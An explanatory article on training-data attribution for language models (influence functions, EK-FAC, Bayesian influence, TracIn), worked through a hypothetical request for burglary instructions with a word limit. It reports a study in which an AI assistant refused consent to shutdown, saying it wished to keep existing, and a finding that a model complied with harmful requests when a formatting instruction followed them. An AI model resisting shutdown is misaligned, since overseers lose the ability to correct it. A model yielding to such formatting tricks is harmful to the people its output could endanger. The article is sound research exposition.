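# Tracing a language model's response on a novel input to the training examples behind it

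## What it means for training examples to drive a response

Training-data attribution estimates how much each training example contributed to something a model did. *A Survey of Data Attribution* (Deng, Hu and colleagues, 2025) breaks the task into three choices: which behaviour to explain, which units of training data to credit (single examples, groups or whole datasets), and how to measure the influence of those units on the behaviour. People use the scores to choose training data, trace a stated fact to its source and look for poisoned examples. Attribution is harder when the model is responding to a request unlike anything in its training data.

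Suppose a user asks a language model how to break into a neighbour's house and adds "in no more than 50 words". The developers trained the model on thousands of examples to refuse requests like the first part, and on thousands of others to follow instructions like the second, but no training example combines them. The model may refuse, or it may explain how to break in within 50 words. Which training examples explain its response? In a similar real case, *Probe-Based Data Attribution* (Xiao and Aranguri, 2026) found that the open model OLMo 2 7B sometimes complied with harmful requests when a formatting instruction followed them. Unlike in the hypothetical case, its training data included mislabelled examples that favoured compliance.

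### How an example gets into a model

A language model is a function with a very large number of adjustable values, called parameters. Given some text, it assigns a probability to every possible next token (a word or part of a word). The log-probability of a response is the sum of the logarithms of its tokens' probabilities, where each probability is calculated given the prompt and the tokens before it. For example, if a three-token response has token probabilities of 0.5, 0.2 and 0.9, its probability is 0.09 and its log-probability is about −2.4. A log-probability closer to zero means the response is more likely.

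Training lowers a loss, a number that is high when the model does badly on an example. For ordinary text, the loss is usually the average negative log-probability of its tokens. The gradient of the loss gives, for each parameter, the rate at which the loss would rise if that parameter increased. A training step computes the gradient on a small batch of examples and moves every parameter slightly in the direction that lowers the loss. An example affects the model only through these small moves, and attribution is a problem because the finished parameters do not show which example caused which move. But developers often save copies of the parameters during training, called checkpoints.

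Chat models are trained in several stages. In pretraining, the model learns to predict a very large body of general text. In supervised fine-tuning, it learns to reproduce model answers to prompts. Preference training then uses prompts paired with an accepted and a rejected response, and pushes the model towards the accepted one and away from the rejected one. In reinforcement learning, the model writes its own responses, a scoring procedure grades them, and training makes the high-scoring ones more likely. In *2 OLMo 2 Furious*, the OLMo Team (2025) released a family of chat models along with the full training data and thousands of checkpoints, which few developers do.

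In the burglary case, every training stage could matter. The refusals and the habit of keeping to a word limit probably come from fine-tuning and preference pairs. Whatever the model could put into a burglary guide comes mostly from pretraining.

### Three senses of "drove"

When someone claims that a training example drove a response, they may mean that the example resembles it. *OLMoTrace* (Liu, Blanton and colleagues, 2025) presents a system that finds, in about 4.5 seconds, distinctive stretches of an OLMo model's response that occur word for word in the training data. Other tools compare meaning instead of wording. Resemblance takes little compute to measure and is easy to check by eye, but Liu and colleagues warn against reading the retrieved documents as causes of the output. *Unifying Corroborative and Contributive Attributions in Large Language Models* (Worledge, Shen and colleagues,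 2023) similarly distinguishes sources that support what an output states, which need not be in the training data, from training sources that influenced the model to produce it.

The claim may instead be counterfactual, meaning that if the example had been missing from the training data, the response would have been different, or at least less likely.

Saying that a training example drove a response may also mean that the example helped build the internal process that ran when the model answered, even if something else would have built it without the example.

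A training example may resemble the exchange, make the response more likely, or help form the machinery behind it, and doing one of these doesn't imply doing the others. Suppose the model refuses the burglary request, and its training data includes three items. The first is a request for a bread recipe in no more than 50 words, followed by a recipe within that limit. It shares the user's phrasing, but deleting it would leave the refusal roughly as likely as before. The second is a refusal to explain how to forge a prescription. It has almost no words in common with the burglary request, yet deleting it would make the refusal a little less likely. The third is a page of repetitive XML code from pretraining, which helped form the machinery by which the model picks up a pattern in its prompt and continues it. The page doesn't resemble anything in the exchange, and deleting it would probably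 make no difference by the end of training, since plenty of other repetitive text would have formed the same machinery slightly later.

The case is invented, but experiments have found each kind of disagreement. In *Elucidating the Design Space of LM Data Attribution*, Yu, Wang and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned a model on made-up functions that each return a constant value, so only the documents defining a function could have taught the model its output. They then added distractor documents that copied the test questions' exact format but concerned other functions. A distractor looks more like the question than the true source does, but it cannot have supplied the answer. Plain word matching still did well on this benchmark because the odd function names appeared in both the questions and the right documents. Resemblance can therefore lead to the cause when a rare word links the two, but a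 refusal has no such word.

Real facts show a milder version of the same split. Chang, Rajagopal and colleagues (2024), in *Scalable Influence and Fact Tracing for Large Language Model Pretraining*, looked for the passages behind factual answers from models of up to 8 billion parameters. Word matching was better at finding passages that state the fact, while a gradient-based method was better at finding passages that made the right answer more probable after one extra training step on them. Many of those passages did not state the fact but strengthened general expectations, such as which names are common or what sort of thing answers a question of that type. One extra step at the end of training is only a proxy for removing the passage from the start. The gap between the two kinds of passage narrowed as models and training sets grew, but it remained at the sizes tested.

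In *On Representational and Functional Alignment of Training Data Attribution Methods*, Schoenegger and Roth (2026) compared the rankings that 12 methods produced on fine-tuned versions of seven base models. Methods that use the same kind of information (gradients, internal states, embeddings or wording) agreed at least partly. Methods that use different kinds agreed little, and the rank correlation between gradient methods and embedding similarity was negligible. Schoenegger and Roth did not retrain any models, so they cannot show which ranking is closer to the truth, but their results make it hard to defend using a similarity search in place of an estimate of effect. They also found that several methods that don't rely on wording placed safety refusals next to answers about the model's knowledge cutoff date, although the topics are unrelated. The two may share the behaviour of answering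 with a stock statement instead of doing a task.

Research on induction heads provides a case similar to the XML page. These heads are model components that continue repeated patterns. If "A B" appeared earlier in the text and "A" appears again, they raise the probability of "B". Chen, Luo and Pan (2026), in *Mechanistic Data Attribution*, identified the pretraining text that contributed most to these heads in small models, much of it repetitive LaTeX and XML. Deleting that text suppressed or delayed the heads, while deleting the same amount of random text had almost no effect. By the end of training, though, the heads in the altered runs had reached similar strength. The XML therefore appears to have driven the formation of the heads when early checkpoints are compared, but to have had little effect when finished models are compared.

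### The measured quantity and the leave-one-out effect

Most attribution methods aim at the counterfactual sense, which has the advantage that an experiment can prove a claim wrong. To make this sense exact, one first has to represent what the model did as a number computed from the trained model. This number is called the measured quantity, and the method estimates how it depends on the training data. Park, Georgiev and colleagues (2023) call it the model output function in *TRAK* and stress that the right choice depends on the problem. For language models, a common choice is the log-probability of a particular response, or its negative, which is a loss.

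The choice of measured quantity matters because a model usually draws its response at random from the probabilities it computes. The same model may refuse the burglary request nine times and comply the tenth. Training data can explain why the odds were nine to one, but not why the tenth draw fell as it did. One can also compute the log-probability of a response the user never saw, such as the guide that the model did not write. A single response's log-probability can mislead when two behaviours compete, because an example that teaches fluent English may make both the refusal and the guide more likely. The usual remedy is to measure the response contrast, which is the log-probability of one response minus that of its rival.

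With the measured quantity fixed, the leave-one-out effect of an example is the change in that quantity when one removes the example and trains the model again. Write *f* for the measured quantity, *θ* for the parameters after training on everything, and *θ*₋*z* for the parameters after training on everything except example *z*. Then:

leave-one-out effect of *z* = *f*(*θ*₋*z*) − *f*(*θ*)

Suppose the refusal has a log-probability of −12.0 under the full model and −12.3 under a model trained without the forged-prescription example. The effect of removing the example is −0.3, which is negative because the refusal became less likely. Since e^0.3 is about 1.35, the example had made this exact refusal about 35% more likely. Sign conventions vary between papers. *A Bayesian Approach To Analysing Training Data Attribution In Deep Learning* (2023) defines the effect on the loss, so a helpful example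 has a positive effect. Anthropic's *Tracing model outputs to the training data* (2023) considers the effect of adding a second copy of the example instead of removing the first.

A leave-one-out effect near zero is weak evidence that an example was unimportant. If the training data contain a thousand similar refusals, removing any one leaves 999 that train the same behavior, so all thousand may have leave-one-out effects near zero. Removing all of them could cause the model to write a guide instead of refusing. The effect of removing examples together is called the group effect. *Training Data Influence Analysis and Estimation* (Hammoudeh and Lowd, 2022) reports that the group effect of related examples is often greater than the sum of their separate effects. Developers teach refusal and instruction-following through large sets of overlapping examples, so the group effect is probably more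 informative than the leave-one-out effect in the burglary case.

Reinforcement learning complicates the definition because the model's own responses become training data. Removing an early example therefore also changes what the model later writes and trains on. *Data Attribution in Adaptive Learning* (2026) argues that the quantity being estimated should include these later changes.

### Why the effect needs an estimate

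The definition can be applied directly by training a model without one example and comparing it with a model trained on all the data. This leave-one-out method requires a separate training run for each example tested, and one run per dataset is not enough. Training involves chance, mainly in the starting parameters and the order of the examples, so two runs on identical data give somewhat different models. Removing one example among many usually changes the model less than this variation does. *Distributional Training Data Attribution* (2025) describes leave-one-out as noisy rather than broken, meaning that the effect exists but one has to average over many runs to see it.

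*LoRIF* (2026) shows how many training runs it takes to carefully measure the effect of removing single training examples. It tested 50 examples from a set of only 1,024 training sequences, using GPT2-small, a tiny model by current standards. For each of 50 random seeds, it trained one model on the full set and 50 models that each lacked one of the tested examples. Models with the same seed had the same starting parameters and data order, so that little but the missing example could differ. This took 2,550 training runs. Testing all 1,024 sequences the same way would take 51,250.

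Leave-one-out retraining is impractical for a full-size model. Liu and colleagues count 3.2 billion documents in the training data of OLMo 2 32B, so a single pass would mean training a 32-billion-parameter model 3.2 billion times. Restricting the question to preference pairs still leaves many runs. Xiao and Aranguri's version of that stage has 378,341 pairs, so the stage would have to be repeated 378,341 times before any averaging. The retrained models could at least be reused for every later prompt, since evaluating a finished model takes little compute.

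Nearly everyone therefore estimates the effect of removing a training example. Some methods use gradients from an existing model to estimate how it would have differed without a given example. Others train a manageable number of models on random subsets of the data and fit a simple formula to the results. Both kinds of method produce an attribution score, the number assigned to one training example for one measured quantity. The score can be misleading because the approximation is poor, or because the effect of removing one example was the wrong quantity to estimate.

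### Causes in training and the computation that ran

Even a perfect measurement of a training example's effect would show only how the example shaped the model's parameters, not what the model computed while answering. That computation is the subject of mechanistic interpretability (the study of a network's internal workings). Chen and colleagues point out that, conversely, interpretability can describe what a circuit computes without revealing which data gave rise to it.

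Suppose someone deletes the refusal examples, retrains the model, and gets the burglary guide. This shows that those examples were needed for the refusal, but not how the original model computed it. The result is equally consistent with a model that detected both the harm and the word limit and gave priority to the harm, and with one in which the word limit played no part because "how to break into" had already made an apology the most likely opening. These two models could respond differently to the next unusual request. Telling them apart requires examining the model's internal activity while it answers, or altering that activity and checking whether the response changes.

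## Influence functions: estimating the effect of removing an example

An influence function estimates the leave-one-out effect from a single trained model, using calculus instead of retraining. Hampel introduced the idea in robust statistics in 1974 to study how far one observation can move an estimate. *Understanding Black-box Predictions via Influence Functions* (Koh and Liang, 2017) brought it into deep learning, and many later gradient-based methods use that paper's formula or a simplified form of it.

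### Deriving the formula

The derivation treats removal as a change of weight. Training minimises the average loss over *N* examples, so each example carries a weight of 1/*N*. Suppose one example, *z*, receives a small extra weight *ε*. Training then minimises

*J*(*θ*) + *ε* *L*(*z*, *θ*)

where *J* is the average loss over the whole training set and *L*(*z*, *θ*) is the loss on *z*. Setting *ε* to −1/*N* cancels the weight that *z* already had, which amounts to removing it.

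Write *θ*(*ε*) for the parameters that minimise this sum. The gradient is zero at a minimum, so

∇*J*(*θ*(*ε*)) + *ε* ∇*L*(*z*, *θ*(*ε*)) = 0

Differentiating with respect to *ε*, and then setting *ε* to zero, gives

*H* d*θ*/d*ε* + ∇*L*(*z*, *θ*) = 0, and therefore d*θ*/d*ε* = −*H*⁻¹ ∇*L*(*z*, *θ*)

Here *H* is the Hessian, the matrix of second derivatives of *J*, which describes the curvature of the training loss. The example's gradient gives the direction in which extra weight pushes the parameters, and the inverse Hessian converts that push into a displacement. The same push moves the parameters a long way where the loss is nearly flat, but barely moves them where it curves steeply, because even a small move there would sharply raise the loss on the other examples.

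Finally, multiplying by the gradient of the measured quantity *f* shows how much the displacement changes *f*:

influence of *z* on *f* = −∇*f*(*θ*)ᵀ *H*⁻¹ ∇*L*(*z*, *θ*)

The leave-one-out effect is then approximately −1/*N* times this influence.

A model with one parameter illustrates both the method and its error. Suppose the model predicts a single number, its loss on each data point is half the squared difference, and the data are 1, 2, 3 and 6. The best prediction is the average, 3, and the curvature is 1. The gradient of the loss on the 6 is 3 − 6 = −3, so extra weight on the 6 raises the prediction at a rate of 3 per unit. Removing the 6 changes its weight by −1/4, so the formula predicts a move of −0.75, to 2.25. The average of the remaining numbers is actually 2. The formula underestimates the move because it extends the slope at *ε* = 0 in a straight line. With 100 data points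 instead of four, it would underestimate the move by 1%.

With this sign convention, a positive influence means that extra weight on *z* raises *f*. If *f* is the log-probability of refusing the burglary request, examples with positive influence support the refusal. The leave-one-out effect has the opposite sign, because removing an example reduces its weight. The forged-prescription refusal, whose removal lowered the log-probability by 0.3, would therefore have a positive influence. Sign conventions vary between papers, so published scores can't be compared without checking them. When *f* is a loss, as in Koh and Liang's paper, a positive influence marks a harmful example. *Explaining Black Box Predictions and Unveiling Data Artifacts through Influence Functions* (2020) adds a minus sign so that positive scores mark supporting examples, and *Under the Influence* (Sindlinger, Güven and colleagues,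 2026) also flips the sign.

The curvature term, the Hessian, can change which examples look helpful. Koh and Liang trained a simple classifier to tell handwritten 1s from 7s, then scored how each training image influenced the classifier's prediction for a test image of a 7. Many of the training 7s made the model less sure that the test image was a 7, but leaving out the Hessian made every 7 look helpful and every 1 look harmful. Similarly, some refusals in the training data may not support refusing the burglary request.

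They also found that examples with a high training loss get larger influence scores. A refusal that the model already reproduces almost perfectly has a gradient near zero, so its score is near zero too. Removing a group of such examples can still have a large effect, just as it can when each example's leave-one-out effect is small.

The user's request enters the formula only through ∇*f* and doesn't have to resemble any training example, so one can compute scores for the burglary request in the same way as for a request the developers trained on directly. But the formula produces a complete ranking however unusual the request is, and the ranking doesn't show whether the estimates are accurate.

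### Replacing the inverse Hessian

The Hessian has one row and one column for every parameter. For a model with 52 billion parameters, it has about 2.7 × 10²¹ entries, so the matrix is far too large to store, let alone invert.

Koh and Liang avoided building the matrix. Multiplying the Hessian by a single vector takes about as much computation as a gradient, and repeating such products gives an increasingly good approximation of *H*⁻¹∇*f*. They used two standard procedures, conjugate gradients and a faster one based on random samples of the data (later papers call it LiSSA). Once they had *H*⁻¹∇*f* for a test input, scoring a training example took only its gradient and a dot product. But every new query requires a new series of Hessian products, often thousands of them.

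*Studying Large Language Model Generalization with Influence Functions* (Grosse, Bae and colleagues, 2023) combines several approximations to replace the Hessian with a matrix that is easy to invert.

Damping adds a small constant *λ* to the curvature in every direction, because the curvature matrix has no inverse if the loss is flat in some direction. It also limits how far the parameters can move in those flat directions.

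The Gauss-Newton approximation deals with negative curvature, which occurs when the parameters are not at a minimum. The training loss curves partly because it is a curved function of the network's outputs, and partly because the outputs are a curved function of the parameters. Gauss-Newton keeps only the first source of curvature and treats the outputs as a linear function of the parameters. The usual language-model loss is bowl-shaped as a function of the outputs, so the Gauss-Newton matrix, *G*, never has negative curvature. The practical formula replaces *H*⁻¹ with (*G* + *λI*)⁻¹, where *I* is the identity matrix.

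*G* is still as large as *H*. K-FAC (Kronecker-factored approximate curvature), which Martens and Grosse introduced in 2015, makes it manageable with two assumptions. The first is that the layers of the network are independent, which leaves one block of the matrix per layer. Within a layer, the gradient for each weight is the product of an input to the layer and an error signal at its output. The second assumption is that these inputs and error signals are statistically independent, which reduces each block to two small matrices, one for the inputs and one for the error signals. For a layer with 1,000 inputs and 4,000 outputs, the full block would have 16 trillion entries, while the two small matrices together have 17 million.

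EK-FAC (eigenvalue-corrected K-FAC), from George and colleagues in 2018, keeps the directions that K-FAC finds but measures the curvature along each one directly from gradients. Grosse and colleagues wanted this correction because the gradient for a transformer weight is a sum over all the tokens in a sequence, and K-FAC's assumptions ignore how those tokens depend on each other. They fitted the two small matrices as if the tokens were independent, then used the exact summed gradients to measure the curvature. The correction may matter less than it appears to, because Sindlinger and colleagues found that it did not clearly improve attribution in their tests and used plain K-FAC.

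With EK-FAC in place, the work divides as follows:

| How often | Computation |
| --- | --- |
| Once per model | Fit the curvature approximation on a sample of training text |
| Once per query | Compute the gradient of the measured quantity and multiply it by the damped inverse |
| Once per training example | Compute the example's gradient and take its dot product with each query's vector |

The training gradients now take most of the time. Computing them for the whole pretraining text costs about as much as pretraining did.

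### The first use on large language models

Grosse and colleagues computed influence functions for four pretrained language models, with about 810 million, 6.4 billion, 22 billion and 52 billion parameters. The largest earlier application they knew of was to image models with 300 million parameters. They estimated how training examples affect the log-probability of a completion given its prompt. The prompts included factual sentences to complete, arithmetic word problems, code with disguised variable names, and conversations with an AI assistant. To save computation, they counted only the influence that passes through the multilayer perceptron layers, which hold most of a transformer's parameters, and treated the attention layers as fixed.

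They narrowed the search over training text in two ways. One was to keep only the 10,000 sequences that best matched the query by TF-IDF, a keyword-search score that favours rare shared words. This takes little compute, but it misses cases where the model generalises between texts that share little wording. For the burglary request, it would probably keep articles about break-ins and discard the forged-prescription refusal.

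The alternative, query batching, scans unfiltered text but computes each training gradient once for many queries. Storing many query vectors at once takes a lot of memory, so they compressed each vector, which barely changed the scores. They estimated that for most queries, about 5 million unfiltered sequences would contain at least ten as influential as the keyword filter's top ten. They scanned at least 10 million, which is only a fraction of the pretraining text.

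The clearest pattern was that the link between a query and its most influential training sequences became more abstract as models grew. In one query, a user asks an AI assistant to consent to being shut down, and it refuses, saying it would like to continue existing and learning. For the smallest model, the top 20 sequences shared little with this exchange except short strings of words. One was a news report arguing that a coalition government had no right to "continue existing". For the largest model, the top sequence was science fiction in which a lonely ship's computer pleads with its crew to stay, and the next described a man close to death in a desert.

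Another query concerned an assistant with separate modules for helpfulness and harmlessness. The user asked whether the modules should take turns overriding each other, and the assistant rejected the idea because it "encourages a race to the bottom". For the smallest model, the top sequence used the same phrase in a comment about parody. For the largest model, the top sequence discussed how to design an AI agent's objectives so that it doesn't cause damage. The response is ordinary advice about a conflict between two aims, so the scores don't show how the model itself would resolve such a conflict.

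Translating queries gave similar results. Grosse and colleagues took the most influential English sequences for two queries and measured their influence on Korean and Turkish versions of the same queries. This influence was negligible in the smallest model and grew with model size.

The largest model's generalisation was still oddly sensitive to the order of phrases. A training sequence had a significant influence only if phrases related to the prompt came before phrases related to the completion. Reversing the order brought the influence close to zero. If the same holds for refusals, a document that quotes an apology before describing the harmful request would contribute little to the model's refusal of the burglary request.

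For role-playing queries, including the shutdown conversation, the influential sequences mostly showed or described similar behaviour. Grosse and colleagues concluded that the model was imitating such texts rather than planning in a sophisticated way. The influence rankings fit that explanation, but they cover only part of the training text and part of the network, so they are suggestive at best.

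Influence was also spread widely. For the 22-billion-parameter model, the top 1% of sequences accounted for 12% to 52% of the total positive influence, depending on the query. In the largest model, no sequence scored above 1 for any of the eight queries plotted. A score of 1 means that adding one more copy of the sequence would multiply the response's probability by about 2.7. A list of the ten most influential sequences therefore leaves out most of what made a response likely.

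The most important limit for the burglary case is that Grosse and colleagues analysed only pretraining. The conversations came from a fine-tuned assistant that was larger than any of the four models they studied. They say their results show which sequences helped put a response into the model's initial repertoire, not why the finished assistant gave that response instead of another. Refusing the burglary request and writing the guide are probably both in the repertoire after pretraining, and later training stages likely determine which one the assistant does.

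Later work has supported some of these findings and qualified others. Sindlinger and colleagues summarise the 2023 study as showing that surface features drive influence, but that description fits its smallest model better than its largest. They object that earlier studies at this scale never verified that high-scoring pretraining examples have the property that matters for the output. In their controlled tests, the high-scoring examples were relevant on average but did not always contain the property themselves. Their models were the size of GPT-2 small and medium, so the tests do not show whether influence becomes more abstract at 52 billion parameters.

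### Reasoning questions and procedural documents

A model that correctly answers an arithmetic question may have seen that exact calculation in training, or it may have learned a method that works for any numbers. *Procedural Knowledge in Pretraining Drives Reasoning in Large Language Models* (Ruis, Mozes and colleagues, 2024) uses EK-FAC influence functions to look for evidence of which explanation is right. Of the work on influence functions in pretraining, it comes closest to addressing the problem of novel inputs.

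Ruis and colleagues studied two Cohere models, with 7 billion and 35 billion parameters, trained on the same data. Each model answered 40 factual questions and 40 reasoning questions. The reasoning questions covered two-step arithmetic for the smaller model, linear equations for the larger one, and the slope of a line through two points for both. They then scored 5 million pretraining documents of 512 tokens each, about 2.5 billion tokens in total, drawn from across the training run. The scores measured each document's influence on the whole response, including the written-out steps.

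Documents that influenced one reasoning question tended to influence others of the same type. Across all 5 million documents, the scores for two slope questions with different numbers were clearly correlated, while the scores for questions from different reasoning tasks, and for most pairs of factual questions, were not. To check whether slope questions were correlated only because they look alike, Ruis and colleagues repeated the experiment with control questions that had similar wording but needed no reasoning. The correlation mostly disappeared, though some of the original correlation did seem to come from how the reasoning steps were formatted.

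They next searched the 500 most influential documents for the answers. They found answers to 55% of the factual questions for the 7-billion-parameter model and 30% for the 35-billion-parameter model, which was given more obscure questions. For reasoning questions, they found answers only twice with the smaller model and never with the larger. The sample did contain some of the answers to individual reasoning steps. A partial search found documents with such answers for 13 of the 20 arithmetic questions, but those documents did not rank in the top 500.

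The high-ranking documents often showed a method instead. Documents that explained how to calculate a slope, in code or in mathematical notation, reached the top 100 for 16 of the 20 slope questions with the smaller model and for all 20 with the larger. One was a JavaScript function that computes the equation of a line. Documents from the programming and question-answering site StackExchange appeared near the top about ten times as often as expected by chance, although code was also overrepresented among the documents with the most negative influence.

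To compare responses of different lengths, Ruis and colleagues divided each influence score by the response's negative log-probability, a measure of how much information it contains. On this scale, individual documents usually had less influence on reasoning than on factual answers, and their influence varied less from question to question. The researchers take this as a sign that the models draw on a broad set of documents when reasoning.

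Ruis and colleagues tested their scores by retraining, but only on fine-tuning data. When they removed the most influential documents and fine-tuned the 7-billion-parameter model again, its accuracy fell more than when they removed the same number at random or by gradient similarity. They could not repeat this test for pretraining. They also acknowledge that, contrary to their main result, the models might instead rely on documents so rare that a sample of 2.5 billion tokens missed them. They think this is unlikely because the documents that ranked highly were plainly relevant. Single entries in a ranking are less reliable than the overall pattern. For one reasoning question with unusually concentrated influence, the top document was unrelated to the prompt.

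These results suggest looking beyond near copies of the burglary request. If refusing and keeping to a word limit work like general methods, the relevant examples may be refusals and word limits from quite different requests and topics. It is less clear whether refusing is one method or many, because the three mathematical tasks did not share influential documents.

A slope question with new numbers is also less novel than the burglary request, since only one method applies to it. The burglary request calls for two trained behaviours that conflict. Because the scores for different slope questions were so similar, they are better evidence about slope questions as a class than about any one response.

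### The objection that networks break the formula's assumptions

The derivation assumes that the training loss is convex (roughly, shaped like a single bowl) and that training has reached the bottom. A neural network's loss is not convex. Many different parameter settings can fit the training data about equally well, so there is no single optimum whose change the formula could estimate. The derivation also sets the gradient to zero, but developers usually stop training before the loss reaches a minimum, to save money or avoid overfitting, and the gradient is then not zero.

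Koh and Liang knew about the problem. Their estimates closely matched leave-one-out retraining for a simple classifier of handwritten digits, where the assumptions hold. They also reported a match for a small neural network, but in that test they removed the example and continued training from the finished parameters instead of retraining from scratch. Later researchers found that the estimates matched retraining poorly in neural networks, and some concluded that influence functions are fragile.

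Bae, Ng and colleagues (2022), in *If Influence Functions are the Answer, Then What is the Question?*, replied that the formula is a fairly accurate estimate of something other than the leave-one-out effect. They divided the mismatch into five parts:

- The warm-start gap arises because the formula describes a change near the finished parameters, while retraining begins again from random ones.
- The proximity gap comes from damping, which acts as a penalty on moving away from the finished parameters.
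- The non-convergence gap arises because a model that had not finished training would keep changing if training resumed, even with no example removed.
- Linearisation error comes from extending a slope in a straight line, as in the example with four numbers.
- Solver error comes from approximating the inverse.

The warm-start, proximity and non-convergence gaps accounted for most of the mismatch in the networks they tested. Bae and colleagues argue that these gaps are not really errors, because they reflect a different question. They defined the quantity that the formula does estimate and called it the proximal Bregman response function. In the notation used above, it describes the parameters that minimise

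average of *D*ᵢ(*θ*, *θ*ˢ) + *ε* *L*(*z*, *θ*) + (*λ*/2)‖*θ* − *θ*ˢ‖²

where *θ*ˢ stands for the finished parameters, whether or not training had converged. *D*ᵢ is a Bregman divergence, which here measures how far the model's predictions on training example *i* have moved from those of the finished model. The last term penalises changes to the parameters themselves. When *ε* is zero, the finished parameters are the best solution by construction, so the derivation works even for a model that stopped training early. Its result is the formula with (*G* + *λI*)⁻¹.

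In the burglary case, the leave-one-out effect compares the finished model with one trained without the forged-prescription refusal. Bae and colleagues define a quantity based on adjusting the finished model's parameters so that it fits the forged-prescription refusal slightly worse, while its predictions on all the training data stay close to what they were. The quantity measures how much this adjustment changes the probability of the burglary refusal.

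Bae and colleagues trained several image classifiers on handwritten digits and removed 20 randomly chosen examples, one at a time. The table gives the correlation between the influence estimates and the measured change in test loss.

| Network | Retraining from scratch | Retraining from the finished model | Proximal Bregman response function |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Multilayer perceptron | −0.55 | 0.22 | 0.98 |
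| LeNet | −0.19 | 0.32 | 0.93 |
| AlexNet | −0.16 | 0.51 | 0.99 |
| VGG13 | 0.45 | −0.28 | 0.98 |
| ResNet-20 | 0.09 | 0.02 | 0.81 |

Noise may explain part of the mismatch with retraining, but the correlations are low enough that an influence score for a single example is poor evidence of how retraining without it would change the model. Bae and colleagues also trained a two-layer transformer on news text, where the non-convergence gap was the largest part of the mismatch. Linearisation error rose sharply as they removed more examples at once, so adding up scores may give a poor estimate of the effect of removing a large group.

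Grosse and colleagues checked their method, EK-FAC, against the new target, the proximal Bregman response function. On the 810-million-parameter model, EK-FAC agreed with it about as well as the slower LiSSA procedure, and better than a plain dot product of gradients. They did not compare their scores with retraining, and they left open how well the new target captures what happens in training. They expected it to miss changes such as the formation of complex circuits. For example, it would probably miss the effect of the repetitive XML that helps induction heads form early in training, because once the heads exist, a small adjustment near the finished parameters can't show how they formed.

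This reading of the formula is now common. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey of interpretability research, reports that the original formula performs poorly in practice and presents the proximal Bregman version as a way around its unrealistic assumptions. *Steering by Influence* (2026) describes the damped Gauss-Newton formula as the exact influence for this other quantity. The new interpretation explained what researchers' scores had been measuring, but it did not make them better at predicting retraining, because researchers were already using damping and the Gauss-Newton matrix before 2022. Scores of this kind may be enough for finding mislabelled examples, one of the uses Bae and colleagues have in mind, but they are less satisfactory for someone who wants to know whether the model would still have refused if a set of examples had never been in its training data.

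### A Bayesian version without the Hessian

Kreer, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Bayesian Influence Functions for Hessian-Free Data Attribution*, avoid inverting a matrix altogether. They consider a cloud of parameter settings around the finished model, in which settings that fit the training data well are more probable. The influence of an example is then the negative covariance, across this cloud, between the loss on the example and the measured quantity:

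Bayesian influence of *z* on *f* = −Cov(*L*(*z*, *θ*), *f*(*θ*))

Kreer and colleagues draw parameter settings from the cloud by taking training steps with added random noise, while a penalty of strength *γ* pulls the parameters back towards the finished model. At each draw, they run the model on the training examples and queries and record the losses. The forged-prescription example has a positive influence if the burglary refusal tends to become more likely when the loss on the forged-prescription refusal falls.

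When the classical formula is valid, it is the leading term of the Bayesian one, which also includes effects that a linear approximation misses. The Bayesian version works for any differentiable network, whereas EK-FAC covers only certain types of layer, which exclude attention. It can also score every pair of tokens in the same pass. In a model with 2.8 billion parameters, it linked words to their translations, such as "She" and "elle", and numerals to their spellings. Kreer and colleagues report that the Bayesian method predicts the results of retraining about as well as the best classical approximations. It takes less computation than EK-FAC when there are few queries but more when there are many, because EK-FAC can reuse its initial computation for every query.

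The method can produce errors because the cloud is hard to sample accurately for neural networks, and the usual guarantees that the sampling will work may not apply. There is also no established way to choose *γ* or the temperature, a setting that controls how strongly the training data shape the cloud. Both settings help define the influence, so changing them changes the quantity being estimated. However, Kreer and colleagues found that their results were stable over a wide range of settings.

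In their ICLR slides, Kreer, Wu and colleagues (2026) list the limits as about 50 million tokens and models of about 3 billion parameters. Ruis and colleagues had already scanned 50 times as many tokens with a model more than ten times as large. Because the penalty keeps the samples near the finished model, the Bayesian version, like the classical one, describes small changes to that model, not a training run that differed from the start.

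## TracIn and other methods that follow the training run

TracIn goes back over the training run and adds up how much the measured quantity changed each time the model trained on a given example, whereas influence functions start from the finished model. *Estimating Training Data Influence by Tracing Gradient Descent* (Garima, Liu and colleagues, 2020) proposed the method, which needs no inverse Hessian and does not assume that training has reached a minimum.

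### From one training step to a score

In the simplest kind of training, each step uses one example and moves the parameters against the gradient of its loss. If step *t* uses example *z*, then

*θ*ₜ₊₁ = *θ*ₜ − *η*ₜ ∇*L*(*z*, *θ*ₜ)

where *η*ₜ is the learning rate, which sets the size of the step. For a small step, the change in the measured quantity *f* is roughly the gradient of *f* multiplied by the move:

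*f*(*θ*ₜ₊₁) − *f*(*θ*ₜ) ≈ −*η*ₜ ∇*f*(*θ*ₜ) · ∇*L*(*z*, *θ*ₜ)

The TracIn score of *z* is the sum of these changes over every step that used *z*. A positive score means that training on *z* raised *f*. In the 2020 paper, *f* is the loss on a test example and a positive score means that the loss fell, so its formula has no minus sign. In *A Snapshot of Influence*, Hu, Wu and colleagues (2025) write the formula for any measured quantity and apply it to reinforcement learning one round at a time, because the model helps generate the data for each new round.

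Real training averages the gradients of a batch of examples at each step, so TracIn gives each example a share of the change equal to its own dot product divided by the batch size. To check the approximation, Garima and colleagues trained a small handwritten-digit classifier and compared the predicted and actual changes in loss on 100 test images at individual steps. The correlation was 0.978, which shows that the formula works for one step, but not that the sum over all steps predicts the effect of retraining.

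If TracIn used the exact change in *f* at every step, with one example per step, the scores of all the training examples would add up to the total change in *f* over training. TracIn therefore divides that change among the examples, while the leave-one-out effect is how much *f* would differ if one example were removed. The two differ when examples overlap, because TracIn can credit many similar refusals even if removing any one of them would have almost no effect. Garima and colleagues consider this an advantage, but it also means that a high TracIn score doesn't show that the response depended on that particular example.

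### Using saved checkpoints

The full sum needs the parameters at every step, which developers rarely keep. The practical version, TracInCP, adds up the same product over a few saved checkpoints:

TracInCP(*z*, *f*) = −Σᵢ *η*ᵢ ∇*f*(*θ*ᵢ) · ∇*L*(*z*, *θ*ᵢ)

Here *θ*ᵢ stands for the parameters at checkpoint *i*. The derivation assumes that between consecutive checkpoints, the model trains on every example exactly once and the learning rate stays constant. Each checkpoint then stands in for the nearby step at which the model trained on the example.

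Suppose a model has two parameters, and *f* is the log-probability of refusing the burglary request. The training example is a request for a packing list in no more than 50 words, followed by a list within that limit. Early in fine-tuning, this example might teach the model to reply as an assistant instead of continuing the user's text, which makes any assistant reply more likely, including a refusal. Later, when the model already replies as an assistant, the example might mainly teach it to comply with any request that has a word limit.

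| | Early checkpoint | Late checkpoint |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Learning rate | 0.1 | 0.05 |
| Gradient of the loss on the packing list | (−2, 1) | (−1, −2) |
| Gradient of the refusal's log-probability | (3, 1) | (2, −4) |
| Dot product | −5 | 6 |
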